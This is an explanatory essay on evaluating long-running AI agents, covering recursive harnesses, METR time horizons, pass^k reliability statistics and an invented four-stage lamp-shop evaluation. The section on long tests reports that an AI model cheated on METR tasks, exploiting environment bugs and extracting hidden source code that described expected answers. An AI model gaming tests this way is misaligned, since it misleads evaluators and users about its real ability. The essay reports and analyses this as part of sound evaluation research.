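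For example, to count the complaints in 10,000 customer messages, the model could write a program that sends 100 messages at a time to a second model and adds up the counts it returns. No single call has to process all the messages.

The table shows GPT-5's scores on four tasks. Scores on the first three are percentages of correct answers, and scores on the fourth, pairs, include credit for partly correct lists. A harness with "one level" can call ordinary models, and a harness with "three levels" can call models that make further calls of their own.

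| Method | Questions about code (23K to 4.2M tokens) | Research in 1,000 documents (6M to 11M) | Counting (131K) | Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
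| Recursive, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents didn't fit in its context window. When the text was put in a file, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better on these questions than the recursive harness. Most of the gain on very long inputs therefore seems to come from keeping the text outside the context. Recursion mattered much more on the pairs task, where the text was short but required many judgements.

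The comparison with summaries is somewhat unfair. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had the very small GPT-5-nano write the summaries, while the larger GPT-5-mini handled the recursive calls. Better summaries might have scored higher.

With one level of calls, the recursive method cost an average of $0.11 per question about code, compared with $1.31 for repeated summaries. On counting it averaged $0.43, three times as much as GPT-5 alone. The typical recursive run cost less than a typical run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. With two levels of calls, the average for counting rose to $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25.

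This method mainly addresses added text and the amount of work, and each new call also starts without the main model's earlier mistakes. However, the main model can separate facts that belong together when it splits the text, and it also has to write working code. Qwen3-Coder's score on counting fell from 48% with one level to 26% with two, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors that spread through the calls.

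The harness can also help with dependent steps if a program can represent them. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of linked sub-problems, the harness raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. But its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, while its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The hints supply part of the plan, so the 65.6% score doesn't measure what the model can do unaided.

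### Why long tests are not enough

Long tasks are expensive to make and to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. This shortage makes the estimates less precise. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos's 50% horizon. The shortage also makes the estimates more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

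The longer tasks METR added in November 2026 should help, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a model that cheats. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

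| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and judged from other evidence that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research.

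Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Cheating should count as failure if we want to know whether a user would get what they asked for, but to measure ability, it would be better to close the loophole and run the task again. A model that cheats may still be coherent, since it can work consistently toward a high score from start to finish.

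Adding more long tasks wouldn't easily show whether an agent is dependable enough for work that needs 98% success or more. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

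### The chance that every run succeeds

Someone who relies on an agent every day needs to know how often it succeeds repeatedly. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for this agent is almost 100% over eight runs. A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful run.

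We can't calculate pass^k from an average success rate across different tasks. Suppose an agent averages 90% over ten tasks. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, pass^8 is 43%. If it always succeeds at nine and never at the tenth, pass^8 is 90%. Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

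*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows how much a ranking can change when models are judged on repeated success. It tested each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, with a 58.3% success rate, but second on the estimated chance of succeeding in all 20, with 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs was only 17.6%. Kimi-K3 can evidently do most of these tasks, but not reliably, so its developers should look for the cause of its occasional failures before they look for missing skills.

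Running an agent more times doesn't always produce a success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests analysis in several stages. On one group of its tasks, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts at every task, and the same failures recurred.

Small numbers of runs can also mislead. A common estimate of pass^k, which *AgentWorld* (2026) uses, is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

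pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. One task is too little evidence for that claim. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 17% (0.8⁸). The formula is right on average over many sets of ten runs, but its estimate from a single set can be far off.

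*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent that succeeds in every observed run may still have a true success rate below 100%. An agent with a true rate of 74% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in ten runs out of ten, and a 9% chance of succeeding in eight out of eight. Even so, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report a score from a single run or don't give the number of runs.

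### An evaluation in four stages

An evaluation can combine short probes with a long task to find out why an agent fails. The example below adds the agent's own history and the complete job to the two-by-two design, which crosses length with depth. All its results are invented.

An agent keeps a lamp shop's stock records for 40 days. Each evening, it has to find the day's sales in emails and till reports and subtract them from the stock. If fewer than 40 lamps remain, it adds a delivery of 60. It then updates a spreadsheet. The evaluator prepares 20 versions of the task with different data, runs the agent on each version eight times, and records everything.

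The first stage is a short probe that needs the same reasoning. In one probe, a shop starts with 75 lamps, follows the rule above, and sells 30, 20, 55 and 12 lamps over four days. The stock goes to 45, 85, 90 and 78, so the answer is 78. The agent gets 392 of 400 such probes right, or 98%.

In the second stage, the evaluator pauses recordings of the real job at 150,000 tokens, just before the harness compacts the history, and inserts the same 400 probes. Each probe still states the rule and all the numbers. The agent gets 97% right, so neither the added text nor its earlier work seems to harm its reasoning much.

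The third stage chains ten probes together in one new conversation, with each probe starting from the stock the agent reached in the previous one. This makes 40 updates, as many as in the real job. If the agent gets 98% of the probes right throughout, it should complete 82% of the chains (0.98¹⁰). It completes 80 out of 100, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In the fourth stage, the full task, the agent succeeds in only 38 of 160 runs, or 24%. Based on the chain results, errors in the updates alone would probably leave its success rate near 80%, so most of the failures must come from something found only in the full task.

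*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them always, sometimes or never. In the repeated runs here, the agent always solves four versions, never solves 13, and solves three only some of the time. If the failures were random slips, the successes would be spread more evenly. The four versions it always solves have the shortest emails, and those runs finish before the first compaction.

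The evaluator therefore changes the second-stage probe to mention "the shop's restocking rule" without stating it. The agent answers 96% of these probes correctly just before a compaction and 52% just after, because the summary often leaves out the threshold of 40 lamps. When the harness keeps the rule in a note that it never compacts, the agent completes 114 of the 160 runs (71%), which shows that the model could do the job but the harness had been removing an instruction it needed.

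Other agents would show other patterns.

| Short probe | Late in a history | Ten linked probes | Full task | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 71% | 4% | 3% | The reasoning in the probe itself |
| 98% | 70% | 80% | 15% | Added text, or mistakes in the history |
| 98% | 97% | 40% | 30% | The agent's own answers within the chain |
| 98% | 97% | 80% | 24% | Lost instructions, planning, tools or stopping early |
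| 98% | 97% | 80% | 78% | Small errors that add up |

If an agent does badly late in a history, the evaluator can test why by correcting the mistakes in that history while keeping its length the same. Better scores would point to self-conditioning, and unchanged scores to the amount of text. The evaluator can run a similar test on an agent that fails on linked probes by replacing its earlier answers with correct ones.

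The method has weaknesses. Runs that reach 150,000 tokens may differ from those that end sooner, so the histories aren't a random sample. An agent may recognise an inserted probe as a test and answer it more carefully than usual. A real job may also need several kinds of reasoning, and each would need its own probe.

### What to report

A score for an agent should come with a description of the harness, including its version, its tools, and its rules for keeping, deleting or summarising text. Without this, nobody can tell whether a difference between two scores came from the model.

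The report should also give the context size at failure, meaning how much text was in the model's context when it made the first mistake it didn't correct. The total text for the run is a poor substitute because the context may hold only a small fraction of it at any one time, as in Vending-Bench.

The token budget shows whether an agent had enough tokens to finish, which METR checks before it accepts a result. Evaluations should report the number of runs along with the results for each task, because an agent that fails some runs of every task can have the same average as one that fails every run of certain tasks.

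The least familiar item is the repair rate, the share of its own mistakes that an agent corrects in time. Suppose one agent makes 50 mistakes and corrects 45, while another makes five and corrects none. Both leave five uncorrected, but the first needs to make fewer mistakes and the second needs to check its work better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Reporting the repair rate would help to separate these two causes.

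### The case for judging only whole tasks

Dividing some jobs into parts removes what makes them hard. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A set of probes might not test this dependence on earlier work. Users also care about the finished work, and an agent with a weak model but good notes and checks may serve them better than one that does well on every probe.

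This is a good argument for using the full task to judge whether an agent is fit for use. If an agent passes every probe but fails the job, the job's result should count. But a whole-task score doesn't help much in deciding what to repair. In the lamp shop, a developer who saw only the 24% might have spent months training a better model when the harness needed one more line of notes. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was also a whole-task score, and only testing with a second harness showed that the model could play nearly all the games efficiently.
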